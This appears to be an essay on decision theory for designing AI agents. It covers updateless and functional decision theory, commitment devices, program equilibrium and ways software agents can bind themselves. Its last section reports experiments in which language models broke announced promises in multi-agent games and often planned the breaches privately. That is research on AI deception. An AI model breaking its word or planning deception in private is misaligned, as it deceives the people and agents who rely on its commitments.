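Someone can favour hybrid agents and still think the later act is a mistake that the earlier self merely had good reason to make unavoidable. The philosopher David Gauthier argued against that view in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), fifteen years before Dai's proposal. He described a farmer whose crops ripen a week before his neighbour's. She will help him with his harvest if she expects him to help with hers. But he is about to retire to Florida, cares nothing for her and is a poor liar. If he always does what is best for him from that moment on, he will not return her help. Both know this, so they harvest alone and do worse than if they had helped each other.

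Gauthier proposed judging ways of deliberating by their whole effect on a person's life, including the options they open up. On his view, an act is rational if the best way of deliberating leads to it, so it is rational for the farmer to return the help. A defender of ordinary decision theory could say instead that the farmer should make himself irrational in a way that leads him to return the help. Gauthier thought it odd to call a way of deliberating rational and then advise people to get rid of it.

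Gauthier applied this to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich scholar who is very good at reading intentions will pay a woman a million dollars tonight if he believes at midnight that she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow morning. The toxin would make her ill for a day, and she will either have the money or not before she has to drink it. Gauthier imagined that she could have herself strapped to a couch overnight, with a tube in her mouth and a timer to release the toxin. Most people would accept a miserable night and a day's illness for a million dollars. If so, he argued, she would do even better to make up her mind to drink it and skip the couch. DiGiovanni's view of intentions suggests the reply that the couch works because she cannot get up in the morning, but she could still drop a resolution.

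Soares and Fallenstein count Gauthier as a forerunner of policy selection, but the test in his essay is narrower than Dai's rule. He held that one should keep a commitment only if keeping it leaves one better off than never having made any. Someone who has foolishly offered $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50 should still pay, provided it is worth $100 to him. Someone who has promised to go to a trivial meeting, and then remembers a vital interview scheduled for the same time, should break the promise. One should also not carry out a single threat that has failed, since doing so would leave one worse off than never having threatened. By the same test, the agent in the blackmail problem would pay once the virus was out, because refusing would leave it $50 million worse off than an agent that had made no commitment, and the researcher could also foresee that it would pay.

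Dai's rule judges the policy before anyone knows whether the threat will work. In LessWrong's example, Alice threatens to hunt down Bob and beat him up if he steals from her. Carrying out the threat would harm Alice too, but if people seldom steal from someone who carries out such threats, she rarely has to do it, and the policy benefits her overall. So she goes after Bob even when he steals only a small amount. Gauthier's agent is easier to live with, but it gives up this deterrence.

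Joe Carlsmith argues that commitment is a skill worth having. He sees no reason why the traveller's survival should depend on using a bomb to make herself pay, since she might not have one or know how to make one. If she could simply make commitments and keep them, she would always have a way to make herself pay.

The obvious objection is that paying the driver in the city violates a principle the philosopher William MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which is to choose the option that brings the most when you know for certain what each one will bring. Carlsmith finds the principle attractive but not decisive. He warns people who take one box in the original Newcomb's problem that they have already gone much of the way towards rejecting it, because a friend who could see into the opaque box would tell them to take both, whatever was in it, and they still take one. He also suspects that much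 of the remaining disagreement is about words, since both sides think it better to be the kind of traveller who pays but differ over whether to call the payment rational. For someone designing an agent, that label matters less than whether the agent will get out of the desert when it has no bomb.

### When the hybrid and the selector act alike

The comparison that follows is an original derivation from the definitions above, not a published result. Give a hybrid agent and a policy selector the same starting beliefs, the same goals and the same way of evaluating options, and let the hybrid make its commitments at the outset. As before, *g* is the policy of an agent that updates and never binds itself, and *f*\* is the selector's policy. Ties aside, the hybrid behaves exactly like the selector if three conditions hold:

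1. Binding is free, and everyone whose behaviour depends on a commitment believes it.
2. The hybrid's list of commitments covers every situation in which *g* and *f*\* prescribe different actions.
3. Nobody makes a relevant forecast before the hybrid binds itself.

Under the first and third conditions, other people treat a hybrid that has bound itself to an action the same way they treat a selector whose policy prescribes that action. The hybrid can therefore get the selector's expected result by binding itself to *f*\* in the listed situations, and it has reason to, because *f*\* is the best policy by the beliefs the hybrid and the selector share. In all other situations, *g* and *f*\* agree, so updating is enough. But the hybrid must choose its commitments together, because choosing each one separately could lead it to ask for $10 in the coin example.

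When a condition fails, the hybrid loses something. Let *p* be the chance of meeting a given situation, *G* the gain from having the right commitment in place there, and *c* the cost of making it. The hybrid commits if *c* is less than *pG*, so on each listed situation it loses the smaller of *c* and *pG*. For the traveller in the desert, *G* was $979,010, and a $1,000 device would use up very little of it. Doubt about the commitment reduces *G*. The selector has a similar problem, because it gains only when others can forecast its policy. If they can check a bond but cannot follow the agent's reasoning, the hybrid does better.

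The hybrid loses all of *pG* for each situation missing from its list. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stranded in a desert would lose $979 on average if it forgot to list deserts. One omission is minor, but the total loss depends on how many there are, and the hybrid cannot count situations it has not thought of.

The loss from early forecasts depends on how the agents evaluate their options, and there may be no loss if both are causal decision theorists. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a causal agent using policy selection still pays in retro blackmail, where the researcher already has its original code. Policy selection helps there only if the agent treats its choice as also determining what a copy of its reasoning does, or as evidence about the copy.

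### Where the hybrid can gain

Judged by the starting beliefs, the hybrid can at best match the selector. By the imitation argument, the hybrid's behaviour, including any commitments it makes later, is one of the policies the selector considered when it chose the best one by those beliefs. But the starting beliefs may be poor, and a hybrid that waits before binding itself can use better ones.

The selector also learns from most evidence. Its policy can prescribe one response if blackmail turns out to be common and another if it turns out to be rare. The danger comes when the agent's behaviour in one possible world brings a reward only in another. Suppose the agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a benefactor exists. The benefactor pays $10,000 to any agent that would hand a stranger $100 in a world without benefactors. The agent then learns for certain that there is no benefactor,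 and a stranger asks for $100. The selector hands it over, while a hybrid that had made no commitment before learning there was no benefactor keeps the money.

By the starting beliefs, the selector's policy was worth $4,950, but the even chance of a benefactor was only a guess. The policy is worthwhile only if that chance is above about 1%. If a sound estimate would have been one in a thousand, the policy loses about $90 on average. The selector cannot correct the error when it learns that there is no benefactor, because its policy already fixes what it will do in that case. Carlsmith, who is sympathetic to updateless reasoning, says he does not know which beliefs the agent should judge policies from. Few adults would want to follow a plan that looked best to them as children. Badly chosen starting beliefs can do more damage in bargaining. Some updateless theorists would let an agent revise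 its plan when it conceives of a possibility it had missed.

If the hybrid agent waits to commit, someone may forecast its behavior before the commitment can influence the forecast. The agent therefore has to weigh how much it still expects to learn against how soon someone will be able to read its code.

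## The case for a single general commitment

The hybrid agent loses most in the situations it did not think to list. A general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to would cover those too. Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, calls this the great commitment and argues for making it now. "LessWrong-style decision theory" refers to functional and updateless decision theories, which took shape largely on the web forum LessWrong.

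### One promise in place of many

Schmied begins with a case of blackmail. Omega, a near-perfect predictor, threatens to publish something embarrassing about a woman unless she pays $100, and he makes the threat only if he predicts that she will pay. As with the stock-market virus, she should commit to refusing if she can do it in time.

Many other situations have the same structure, and she can't prepare for each of them. Schmied proposes that she commit to the right response in all of them at once and work out the details later. This commitment looks good by definition, since it only requires what it would have been good to commit to. If so, she should make it immediately, before one of these situations arises.

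If her car later breaks down in Parfit's desert, the promise requires her to pay at the cash machine, because in the desert she would have committed to paying.

Dai's updateless agent would also pay, but Dai's followers would call the payment rational. In Schmied's scheme, paying is still irrational according to decision theory, and a separate subject, commitment theory, covers how people should make their future selves act irrationally. The traveller pays out of a kind of loyalty to her past self. She need not believe that her choice in the city influenced the driver in the desert, so a causal decision theorist can accept the promise without giving up causal decision theory. Yudkowsky (2010) had already observed in *Timeless Decision Theory* that causal and evidential agents would, if they could, choose to imitate followers of his theory on a large class of problems. His theory was a forerunner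 of functional decision theory.

The claim that the promise is good by definition needs more argument. In any particular case, it is trivially good to have committed to whatever it was good to commit to. It doesn't follow that an agent should make the promise before it knows what the promise covers, or which beliefs to use in judging what "would have been good". Schmied leaves the content of the promise open on purpose. When a reader worried about locking in a bad commitment, Schmied answered that if the promise turned out to require something crazy, one could decide that one had never meant that.

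This reassurance weakens the promise, just as a loose exit condition weakens a targeted commitment, because a good predictor will foresee when the agent is likely to reinterpret the promise.

### The bomb

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case that tests any promise this broad. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a bomb that will slowly burn her to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion times, simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation showed that she would take the right one. The predictor left a note saying that this was the prediction. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face a predictor again.

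MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If it sees an empty left box, it will take that box, so a real bomb can only result from an error. A commenter pointed out that even an updateless agent takes the right box in that case, because its response to a visible bomb played no part in the prediction. Schmied rewrote the case so that Omega, also long dead, predicted what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in the left box. The right box now contains a glitter bomb, which would take hours to clean up.

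To see what the promise requires, put the cleaning at $100, MacAskill's price for the right box, and suppose that the agent counts its own death as a loss of $10 million. Before Omega makes his prediction, the agent has two commitments to compare:

- If it commits to taking the left box even with a bomb in view, Omega will almost certainly predict this and leave the box empty, so the agent will take it at no cost. The agent burns only if Omega errs. Its expected loss is $10 million divided by a trillion trillion, a thousandth of a trillionth of a cent.
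- If it commits to taking the right box on seeing a bomb, Omega will almost certainly put one there. Its expected loss is almost exactly $100.

Committing to the left box is better unless the agent counts its death as a loss of more than $100 trillion trillion. Omega could also be much less accurate. If the agent counts its death as a $10 million loss, committing to the left box is still better as long as Omega errs less than about once in 100,000 predictions.

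An agent that has made the general commitment and sees the bomb must therefore take the left box and burn. Schmied accepts this, and narrates the agent's last hours to make it believable that someone might go through with it. Functional decision theory also recommends the left box. MacAskill notes that CDT and EDT both recommend the right box, because the agent can already see the outcome of taking each box. He thinks the case shows that functional decision theory violates his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs.

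A hybrid agent that never listed the case also takes the right box. None of its commitments applies, and making one now would achieve nothing, because Omega is dead and the bomb is in place. So it updates on what it sees and spends a few hours cleaning. Even a hybrid that had thought of the case in time might have left it off its list, because if the chance of meeting it were one in a million, a commitment would be worth a hundredth of a cent. The general commitment covers such cases without extra effort. That is its advantage over a list, but it also means the agent can die without saving anyone anything.

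If a trillion trillion agents of each kind faced Omega, about one agent with the general commitment would burn to death, and the rest would pay nothing. Nearly all the hybrids would lose $100, and none would die. Someone choosing a design before Omega makes its predictions has good reason to prefer the general commitment, but the agent looking at the bomb has already learned that it is the unlucky one.

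Several of Schmied's readers refused to go that far. One would give up a few hundred dollars or more to honour an old commitment, but if it meant burning to death, "my past self is on his own". He accepted that he would probably end up cleaning glitter off the floor as a result. Limiting the promise in this way costs only $100 in the bomb case. The loss would be larger with a blackmailer, who could see the limit and threaten something just beyond it.

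Another reader rewrote the ending so that the agent concludes that Omega correctly predicted its nerve would fail. The arithmetic supports this reader. Suppose the agent thinks there is one chance in a billion that its nerve would fail. Omega plants the bomb if he predicts such a failure, and the failure is a million billion times more likely than a mistake by Omega. On seeing the bomb, the agent should therefore expect itself to take the right box. The case works as intended only if the agent has almost unlimited confidence in its own resolve. Schmied grants that anyone who saw something so improbable in real life should question their assumptions, perhaps even their sanity, but holds the agent's beliefs fixed for the sake of the example.

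### Whether a broad promise makes an agent updateless

The commenter interstice suggested to DiGiovanni that if an agent has committed to everything it would have been good to commit to, it's hard to see in what sense it still updates. Interstice argued that even a causal agent that didn't expect a counterfactual mugging would have reason to commit broadly to paying in such cases.

DiGiovanni answered that the two kinds of agent still differ when an agent faces the mugger without having had a chance to commit. In that case, handing over $100 causes nothing good, and only updateless reasoning recommends it. He also objected to the label, arguing that an agent doesn't adopt a different decision theory by committing to a mutually beneficial deal.

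Interstice is right that an agent that has made a sufficiently broad promise will be hard to tell from an updateless agent, if everyone who makes a forecast does so after the promise and can read it. DiGiovanni is right that the agent has to make the promise first, because a promise it could have made but didn't changes nobody's behaviour, and a causal decision theorist has no reason to honour it.

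Even a promise made in time may fall short of full updatelessness. One of Schmied's readers, who had independently thought of a version of the great commitment, argued that it would make an agent updateless only about what the agent learned after committing. Suppose the agent sees a coin land heads on Monday and makes the promise on Tuesday. On Wednesday a reliable predictor asks the agent for $100. He explains that if the coin had landed tails, he would have paid the agent $10,000, provided he predicted that it would hand over $100 on heads.

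An updateless agent pays because it evaluates the policy using beliefs that give tails a 50% chance, and on those beliefs paying is worth $4,950. The other agent already knew on Tuesday that the coin had landed heads. Committing to pay at that point would have lost it $100, so its promise doesn't require it to pay.

| Situation | Hybrid agent | Agent with the general commitment | Updateless agent |
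|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail that the hybrid listed in advance | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Visible bomb, not on the hybrid's list, predicted after the general commitment | right box | left box | left box |
| Mugging over a coin whose result the agent knew before committing | keeps the $100 | keeps the $100 | pays |

The reader saw some good in this limit because it keeps the agent from reaching the stranger conclusions of updateless reasoning, such as that it should try to control whether it exists. The reader also thought the limit doesn't go far enough in other ways, lacks theoretical elegance, and may have little practical effect.

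The limit weakens Schmied's argument more than the reader's mild tone suggests. The case for promising depends on the agent expecting, when it makes the promise, that keeping it will turn out well. That supports a promise to do what would have been good according to the beliefs the agent holds at that time. To match an updateless agent, it would have to promise to act on beliefs it has already abandoned, and by its present beliefs that promise looks worse. This stronger promise therefore needs a further argument. Schmied seems to want it, since the essay describes true updatelessness as working out afresh, for every situation, what it would have been right to commit to.

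The claim that the promise gives the same recommendations as functional decision theory needs a second qualification. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a causal agent gains nothing by committing after it has been separated from its copy, so the promise lets it defect, whereas a functional decision theorist cooperates. Schmied acknowledges that an agent still needs the right account of what would follow from each possible commitment, but treats this as a separate problem. Even so, the promise matches functional decision theory only for agents that already accept much of that theory.

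Yudkowsky, commenting on Schmied's post, made a related objection: a causal agent that makes the promise becomes Son-of-CDT rather than a functional decision theorist.

### One question or two

Keeping commitment theory apart from decision theory assumes that "which act is best?" and "which kind of agent is it best to be?" are separate questions that may have different answers. MacAskill defends this assumption. He argues that the standard that makes an act right need not be the procedure a person should follow, just as a chess player wins by checkmate but plays better by following rules such as developing the queen late. He proposes applying CDT to acts, characters and rules alike. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting may then be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, for instance because others can tell what sort of person they are dealing with.

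The philosopher Kenny Easwaran takes a similar view in a comment on Schmied's post. He holds that CDT and functional decision theory are both right but answer different questions, since CDT evaluates acts and functional decision theory evaluates algorithms for choosing acts. Newcomb problems show that, contrary to what people expect, the best algorithm sometimes doesn't produce the best act. Easwaran sees the same conflict between act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its results, and rule utilitarianism, which judges the rules. He says he has been hinting at this point in academic papers, including the recent *Tickles, iteration, and habits* (2026), written with Levinstein and Shear.

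This distinction appeals to engineers building an agent because they can ask which algorithm to install without settling whether every act it produces is rational. But the distinction doesn't favour the general commitment over the hybrid. Both are algorithms, and the engineers still have to find out which does better given the predictors the agent will meet and the drawbacks of binding. MacAskill expects the answer to be much messier than any of the standard theories, and to depend on facts about the world and on the agent's computing power.

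Yudkowsky told Easwaran that Easwaran had misdescribed the theory. Functional decision theory treats the agent's algorithm as fixed and evaluates its possible outputs, rather than treating the algorithm as something the agent can swap for another. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) also describes the agent as considering which output of its decision function would bring about the best outcome. On this reading, functional decision theory and CDT give competing answers about what to do in front of the boxes, so they can't both be right about the bomb.

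Dai objects for a different reason. He thinks getting the meaning of "rational" right matters more than making functional decision theory's advice easier to accept, partly because he has little idea what concrete advice theories of this kind give. Because rationality is part of what people mean by what one ought to do, he sees no sense in accepting that people should force their future selves to be irrational before ruling out a better theory on which they should always do what is rational. Schmied suggested treating rationality as having two facets, one for choice and one for commitment. Dai worried that winning people over in this way would leave them with a more confused concept in the long run.

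Schmied defends commitment theory, though he doesn't think it is ultimately correct. He offers it as an easier place to start a conversation. In the introduction to his series *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he writes that the full view makes no sense without metaphysical commitments, which he goes on to defend.

For agent designers, Dai's doubt about concrete advice is the more pressing part of his complaint. Redefining "rational" would not change the agent's code, but an engineer would have nothing definite to write if it were unclear what the agent had promised to do.

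Abram Demski, who works on updateless decision theory, objects to the division. Replying to MacAskill, he argued that a decision problem should always specify how agents come to face it. The bomb problem starts with the agent seeing the bomb, but its description includes a predictor and an error rate, so other outcomes were possible. Demski thinks it fair to judge agents by how they do across all of these outcomes, and by that test the agent that would take the left box does best.

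Demski developed the argument in a later essay. Advising an agent at one moment requires only its present beliefs and options. Designing an agent also requires specifying what happens when a given decision procedure runs in the problem, including any runs that a predictor makes. He wants the beliefs that the problem gives the agent to match what actually happens when that procedure faces it. Otherwise, critics may blame a procedure for acting badly in a situation it would never meet.

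He also argues that an agent's decisions fit together because they serve shared purposes, as an animal's organs do, so advice that sets one decision against another is bad for the agent as a whole. This counts against a theory on which the traveller should promise payment but would be irrational to pay. It also counts against the hybrid, though less often, since a hybrid agent has to restrain its later self only in the situations it has listed.

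Demski's argument doesn't fully rule out the two-question view. He describes two ways of requiring an agent's beliefs to fit the problem. The more permissive one, which favours updateless agents, lets a predictor consider how an agent would respond to something that never happens. The stricter one, which favours updateful agents, requires the agent to allow that it may exist only in the predictor's imagination. He prefers the first because it seems more general, but thinks both capture something real.

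He also considers it a drawback of updateless theories that they need a set of starting beliefs, which the decision problem doesn't supply. CDT and EDT can use the agent's current beliefs, although CDT also requires information about what causes what. The general commitment has the same drawback as updateless theories, because an agent must decide which of its past beliefs to consult before it can tell what it would have been good to promise.

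## Whether an artificial agent can bind itself and be believed

An agent makes a targeted commitment using the beliefs it holds at the time, so it does not have to decide which past beliefs to consult. But it needs a way to bind itself, and its counterpart needs to be able to tell that it has done so. The traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker problem had no way to do this, while software agents have several, each with a weakness.

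### Tying one's own hands

The most direct way for an agent to bind itself is to rewrite its own code. It finds the part of its program that would choose in the situation it fears, replaces the choice with a fixed response, and gives up its permission to change that part back. The last step matters because, in the blackmail problem, an agent that had edited itself to refuse but could still undo the edit would stand to gain $50 million by doing so once the virus was out. The agent must also show the new code to the researcher before the researcher decides whether to attack, and give some assurance that it is running that code.

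A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay guessed that supporters of functional decision theory expect agents to adopt it mainly by modifying themselves. Another commenter doubted this, because an AI that adopts a decision theory probably did not clearly follow causal decision theory before. If so, how an agent makes decisions may depend more on whoever trains it than on any change it makes to itself.

Instead of editing itself, an agent can write a successor program that lacks the unwanted option, transfer its money and access to the successor, and shut down. An outsider may find a short new program easier to check than an old one full of patches. The handover has to be complete, though. If the original keeps a password that overrules the successor, or the owner keeps a backup of the original, a blackmailer can threaten whoever still has the power to pay.

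The agent can also leave its later choice open but change what that choice will pay. It might post a deposit, like the escrow account in the blackmail problem. For the traveller, any deposit over $1,000 would be enough, because refusing to pay the driver saves her only $1,000. An enforceable contract works similarly without locking up money in advance, but someone must be able to collect the penalty. Courts deal with people and companies, so the agent's owner would probably have to sign.

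A penalty binds the agent only while breaking the promise is worth less than the penalty. *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty* (Durfee and Singh, 2015) discusses an earlier scheme by Sandholm and Lesser that lets agents drop a commitment by paying a set penalty. The party relying on the commitment usually can't tell how likely the agent is to do so, because that party doesn't know how the agent works internally or how the agent's goals may change.

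### Programs that read each other

If each side can read the other's program, each program can serve as a commitment. In Moshe Tennenholtz's standard account from 2004, each player submits a program instead of an action, and each program receives the other's source code as input before it chooses. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

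Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma each get 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. Each player submits a program to play for them, and both choose one devised by Preston McAfee, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Both players get 7. A player who switched to a different program would face defection and get at most 4, so neither has a reason to switch.

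McAfee's program is brittle because renaming a variable is enough to make it defect. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a sturdier program called FairBot, which looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate rather than wait for each other forever, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, if one can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then one can prove the statement. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". A proof of it would make both FairBots cooperate, so the theorem guarantees that such a proof exists, and with enough time to search they find it.

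Conditional programs can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. Supporting all of these outcomes ordinarily requires repeated play. But conditional programs don't guarantee a good outcome. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that any equilibrium in fixed actions is also a program equilibrium, with programs that ignore their input. Two players who each submit "always defect" are therefore still in equilibrium.

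DiGiovanni disagrees with writers who have treated this kind of cooperation as a reason to abandon CDT. If a causal decision theorist can submit a program that the other side's program will read, the submitted program's text helps cause what the other side does. CDT can then recommend a conditional program for the same reason it recommends a visible bomb in the desert.

A modern AI system is harder to read than ten lines of code because its behaviour depends on a great many numerical weights. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), point out that even with the source code, an observer may be unable to extract the exact probabilities of an agent's actions, but can always estimate them by sampling. If 300 trial runs of the blackmail problem all end in refusal, an observer can be about 95% confident that the agent pays less than 1% of the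 time. The estimate is useful only if the agent behaves in trials as it would under a real threat.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models predict and classify strategies written as programs, and had models play games by submitting programs. Both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerged. Because the code is open, an opponent can check it for deception, but may not find it.

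Some promises would be hard to check even if the agent's code were readable. For example, an agent might promise not to demand more than it would have demanded if the other side had refused to talk. DiGiovanni notes that checking this requires establishing how the agent would have behaved with different beliefs, after other inputs may have affected its decisions. He also thinks cooperative commitments may need to become credible before the agents face a dispute.

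### A contract before Newcomb's problem

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, worked out what binding is worth in one case. Before facing Newcomb's problem, an agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. If it signs, the predictor forecasts that it will take one box, and the opaque box contains $1 million. If it doesn't sign, the predictor is right 99% of the time.

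They compare three decision rules. One evidential rule treats only the agent's next action as evidence about the boxes, and the other treats its whole future policy as evidence. CDT needs only one version, because a causal agent never counts its own choices as evidence. The two evidential rules give the same values here:

| Plan | Either evidential rule | Causal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, take one box | $700,000 | $700,000 |
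| Sign, take both | $699,000 | $699,000 |
| Don't sign, take one box | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't sign, take both | $11,000 | $501,000 |

Both kinds of evidential agent refuse the contract because they will take one box anyway, and they regard that choice as good evidence that the million is there. The causal agent signs, but only if it can do so before the prediction. It would otherwise take both boxes for the extra $1,000, but the contract adds a $2,000 penalty for doing so, so it takes one.

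The causal figures are based on an agent that, without a contract, thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty. Signing is then worth $199,000 more than the best alternative. But an agent that knows it would take both boxes, and trusts the predictor's record, should put the chance that the box is full at 1%. Refusing is then worth $11,000, and the agent should be willing to pay up to $989,000 for the contract.

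The causal agent still finishes $290,000 behind the evidential agents, because it pays $300,000 for the contract while they lose an average of $10,000 to the predictor's mistakes. If the contract cost less than $10,000, the causal agent would come out ahead, because the predictor can be sure of a signed contract but not of a mere disposition to take one box.

In another version, the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. The evidential agents decline for the same reason they would keep the coin covered in counterfactual mugging. Staying ignorant lets them bind themselves without losing anything, as long as nobody tells them the answer.

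### Whether functional decision theory gets the same effect free

Functional decision theorists would say their agents don't need the service that the $300,000 pays for. Noah Topper makes this case in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, which tests the theory by simulating evolution.

In the first simulation, 10,000 agents met in random pairs and played the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given above. A third always defected, as causal decision theorists would, a third always cooperated, and a third followed functional decision theory. Before choosing, each agent received a signal of the other's type that was right 90% of the time. The functional agents cooperated only when the signal indicated another functional agent. Each generation, 1% of agents died and 1% reproduced, with the odds favouring high scorers, and another 0.1% changed type at random.

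In the first generation, the functional agents could expect 6.8 points a game, the defectors 6.1 and the cooperators 3.1. The functional agents came to dominate the population. They also spread when defectors began with a lead of about nine to one, but only if random changes of type kept adding new functional agents. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, the functional agents always defected and did no better than the causal agents. At around 65% accuracy, they eventually took over.

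A second simulation used the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with $10,000 in one box, $1,000 in the other and a predictor that was right 99% of the time. By Topper's formulas, a functional agent expects $9,910 a round and a causal agent $1,100. The functional agents took over so quickly that after 200 generations it made no difference whether the population had started entirely causal. Topper also ran six trials with random payoffs and random predictor accuracy above one half. In three, the functional agents quickly dominated, and the lowest accuracy among those three was about 69%.

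These results don't show that a hybrid agent would lose, because Topper gave the causal agents no opportunity to commit. Suppose a causal agent could buy a bond each round that the predictor sees before filling the boxes. If the predictor were as likely to err about bonds as about dispositions, the causal agent would expect $9,910 less the price of the bond. A $100 bond would leave it 1% behind the functional agent, a small gap that might still matter after many generations of selection. If the predictor never misread a bond, the causal agent would expect $10,000 less the price, and would beat the functional agent whenever the bond cost under $90.

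The first simulation also generously assumes that the functional agents know they share a decision procedure, so each one treats its own choice as settling what another functional agent will do on the same signal. Separately built AI systems might not know whether they share one, even if their designers all favoured the same theory.

### Whether anyone believes an updateless agent

A disposition helps an agent only if others can detect it, and DiGiovanni doubts that they always will. Updating works well in the vast majority of decisions, so he expects it to be the default for most minds. An updateless agent has to resist that default at the critical moment and then reconstruct what would have looked best from a standpoint it no longer has. Other agents know this, and claims of unusual behavior are generally hard to make credible, so they may not believe an agent that says it is updateless.

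Suppose the traveller in the desert is updateless, and such travellers convince the driver only two times in three. With the earlier figures, she can expect two-thirds of $999,000, or $666,000. A deposit that he would trust 99% of the time raises this to $989,010 before costs, so she should pay up to $323,010 for it, just as a causal agent would pay for one. Updateless agents can buy bonds too, and they need them as much as other agents do when nobody can read their reasoning.

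Being able to commit without spending resources is therefore an advantage only where others can read the agent well. In those conditions, a hybrid can often bind itself with little effort too. If a counterpart can inspect a program closely enough to recognise an updateless disposition, it can probably also recognise a few lines of code that rule out paying blackmailers. The resources a hybrid spends on binding itself are therefore a minor objection when it can show its code in time.

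### Keeping a promise when the outcome is uncertain

Refusing to pay a blackmailer is entirely up to the agent, but many useful promises depend on things outside its control, so it may do everything it said it would and still fail. Durfee and Singh propose that an agent keeps a commitment if it follows a policy that, when it made the promise, could be expected to bring about the promised result with at least the promised probability.

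In the paper's example, a robot can open a gate for a human user by flicking a switch that works 70% of the time. The robot can promise at most a 70% chance of opening the gate if it has time for one try, and 91% if it has time for two. If it goes to the switch and tries as often as it promised, it has kept its promise even if the gate stays shut.

The robot may also learn on the way that a crowd is gathering near the switch, which makes the trip less worthwhile than it expected. It may change its plan, but only to one that fits the steps it has already taken and that it could have chosen at the outset without breaking the promise. *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Singh and Durfee, 2017) shows why the agent can't simply make a new plan that meets the original probability from its current position. In the paper's example, an agent promises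 an 80% chance of reaching a certain state in two steps. An unlucky first step can leave it where no plan offers 80%, although it has done nothing wrong.

An agent can also include its reasons for withdrawing in the promise. In a variant with a perfectly reliable switch, there is an even chance that the robot will find a crowd. If there is no crowd, the robot gains 1.01 points by going to the switch. If there is one, it loses 5.01 by going and only 0.81 by turning aside. The robot can promise a 50% chance of opening the gate, then go only when there is no crowd. A user who knows the odds can plan around that promise. For a hybrid agent, this is more honest than promising certainty and hoping that no crowd appears. Such promises suit cooperation better than deterrence, since a blackmailer would still have reason to threaten an agent that pays half the time.

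This standard makes promises harder to verify. The user sees only whether the gate opened, and a shut gate could mean that the robot had bad luck or that it never went near the switch. A faithful robot with one try fails 30% of the time, so one failure is weak evidence of cheating. But it would fail on four out of four separate promises less than 1% of the time, so a user who deals with the robot often can detect cheating. Someone who deals with it once has to inspect its program or watch what it does.

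An agent that learns only about its own costs can always keep its promise by ignoring what it learns. Durfee and Singh leave open the case of an agent that learns how the world works and so may discover that the promised course is much less likely to succeed than it had thought. If the agent may then switch to any plan it likes, the promise means very little, but if it must restore the original odds, it may be unable to. Zhang and colleagues require the promised probability to hold in every environment the agent considers possible. That makes the promise dependable, but the agent can promise only what it could deliver in the worst of those environments.

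### How trained systems behave

Engineers train most current AI agents instead of writing out their decision rules, so it matters which habits training produces. One clue is Bell and colleagues' result that value-based learners can settle only on taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In their version, the predictor knows the probability with which the agent takes one box. With that same probability, one-boxing pays 10 and two-boxing pays 15. Otherwise, one-boxing pays 0 and two-boxing pays 5.

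An agent that always takes one box earns 10 a round, and one that always takes both earns 5. But suppose the learner takes one box 90% of the time. Its one-boxing rounds earn 9 on average and its two-boxing rounds earn 14, so it learns to take both boxes more often. By the time it takes one box only 10% of the time, the averages have fallen to 1 and 6, and two-boxing still earns 5 more. In some other problems, the learner never settles.

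Bell and colleagues' result concerns learners that assign values to actions, and they suggest that a learner that estimated the value of whole policies could in principle avoid the trap. The result doesn't show what today's language models do, since developers train them by other methods. The learners also had no way to bind themselves. A learner that could sign a cheap contract before the prediction would earn higher rewards after signing, and would presumably learn to sign.

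Language models often broke their word in an experiment where nothing enforced it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, put nine models into six one-shot games with groups of three to five players. The researchers told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its move. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases on average, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. They did so 72.9% of the time when they could gain without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when their gain would come at the group's expense. Most models' written reasoning showed little sign that they had noticed they were breaking a promise.

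These models hadn't chosen their announcements, faced no penalty for breaking them, and had been told to maximise their own payout. A causal decision theorist would have broken such promises whenever doing so raised its payout. A second experiment by the same group, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let agents choose their announcements. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of each game, and in every round each agent planned in private, announced a move and then acted. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, all since superseded.

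No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude kept every promise in a game where the group's reward depends on its least hard-working member, but broke 61.9% of its promises in one where somebody has to volunteer to make a sacrifice. Llama broke 10.2% in a fishing game and 98.6% in a game about avoiding a crowded bar. Where agents broke promises most often, their private plans already included more than 90% of the breaches.

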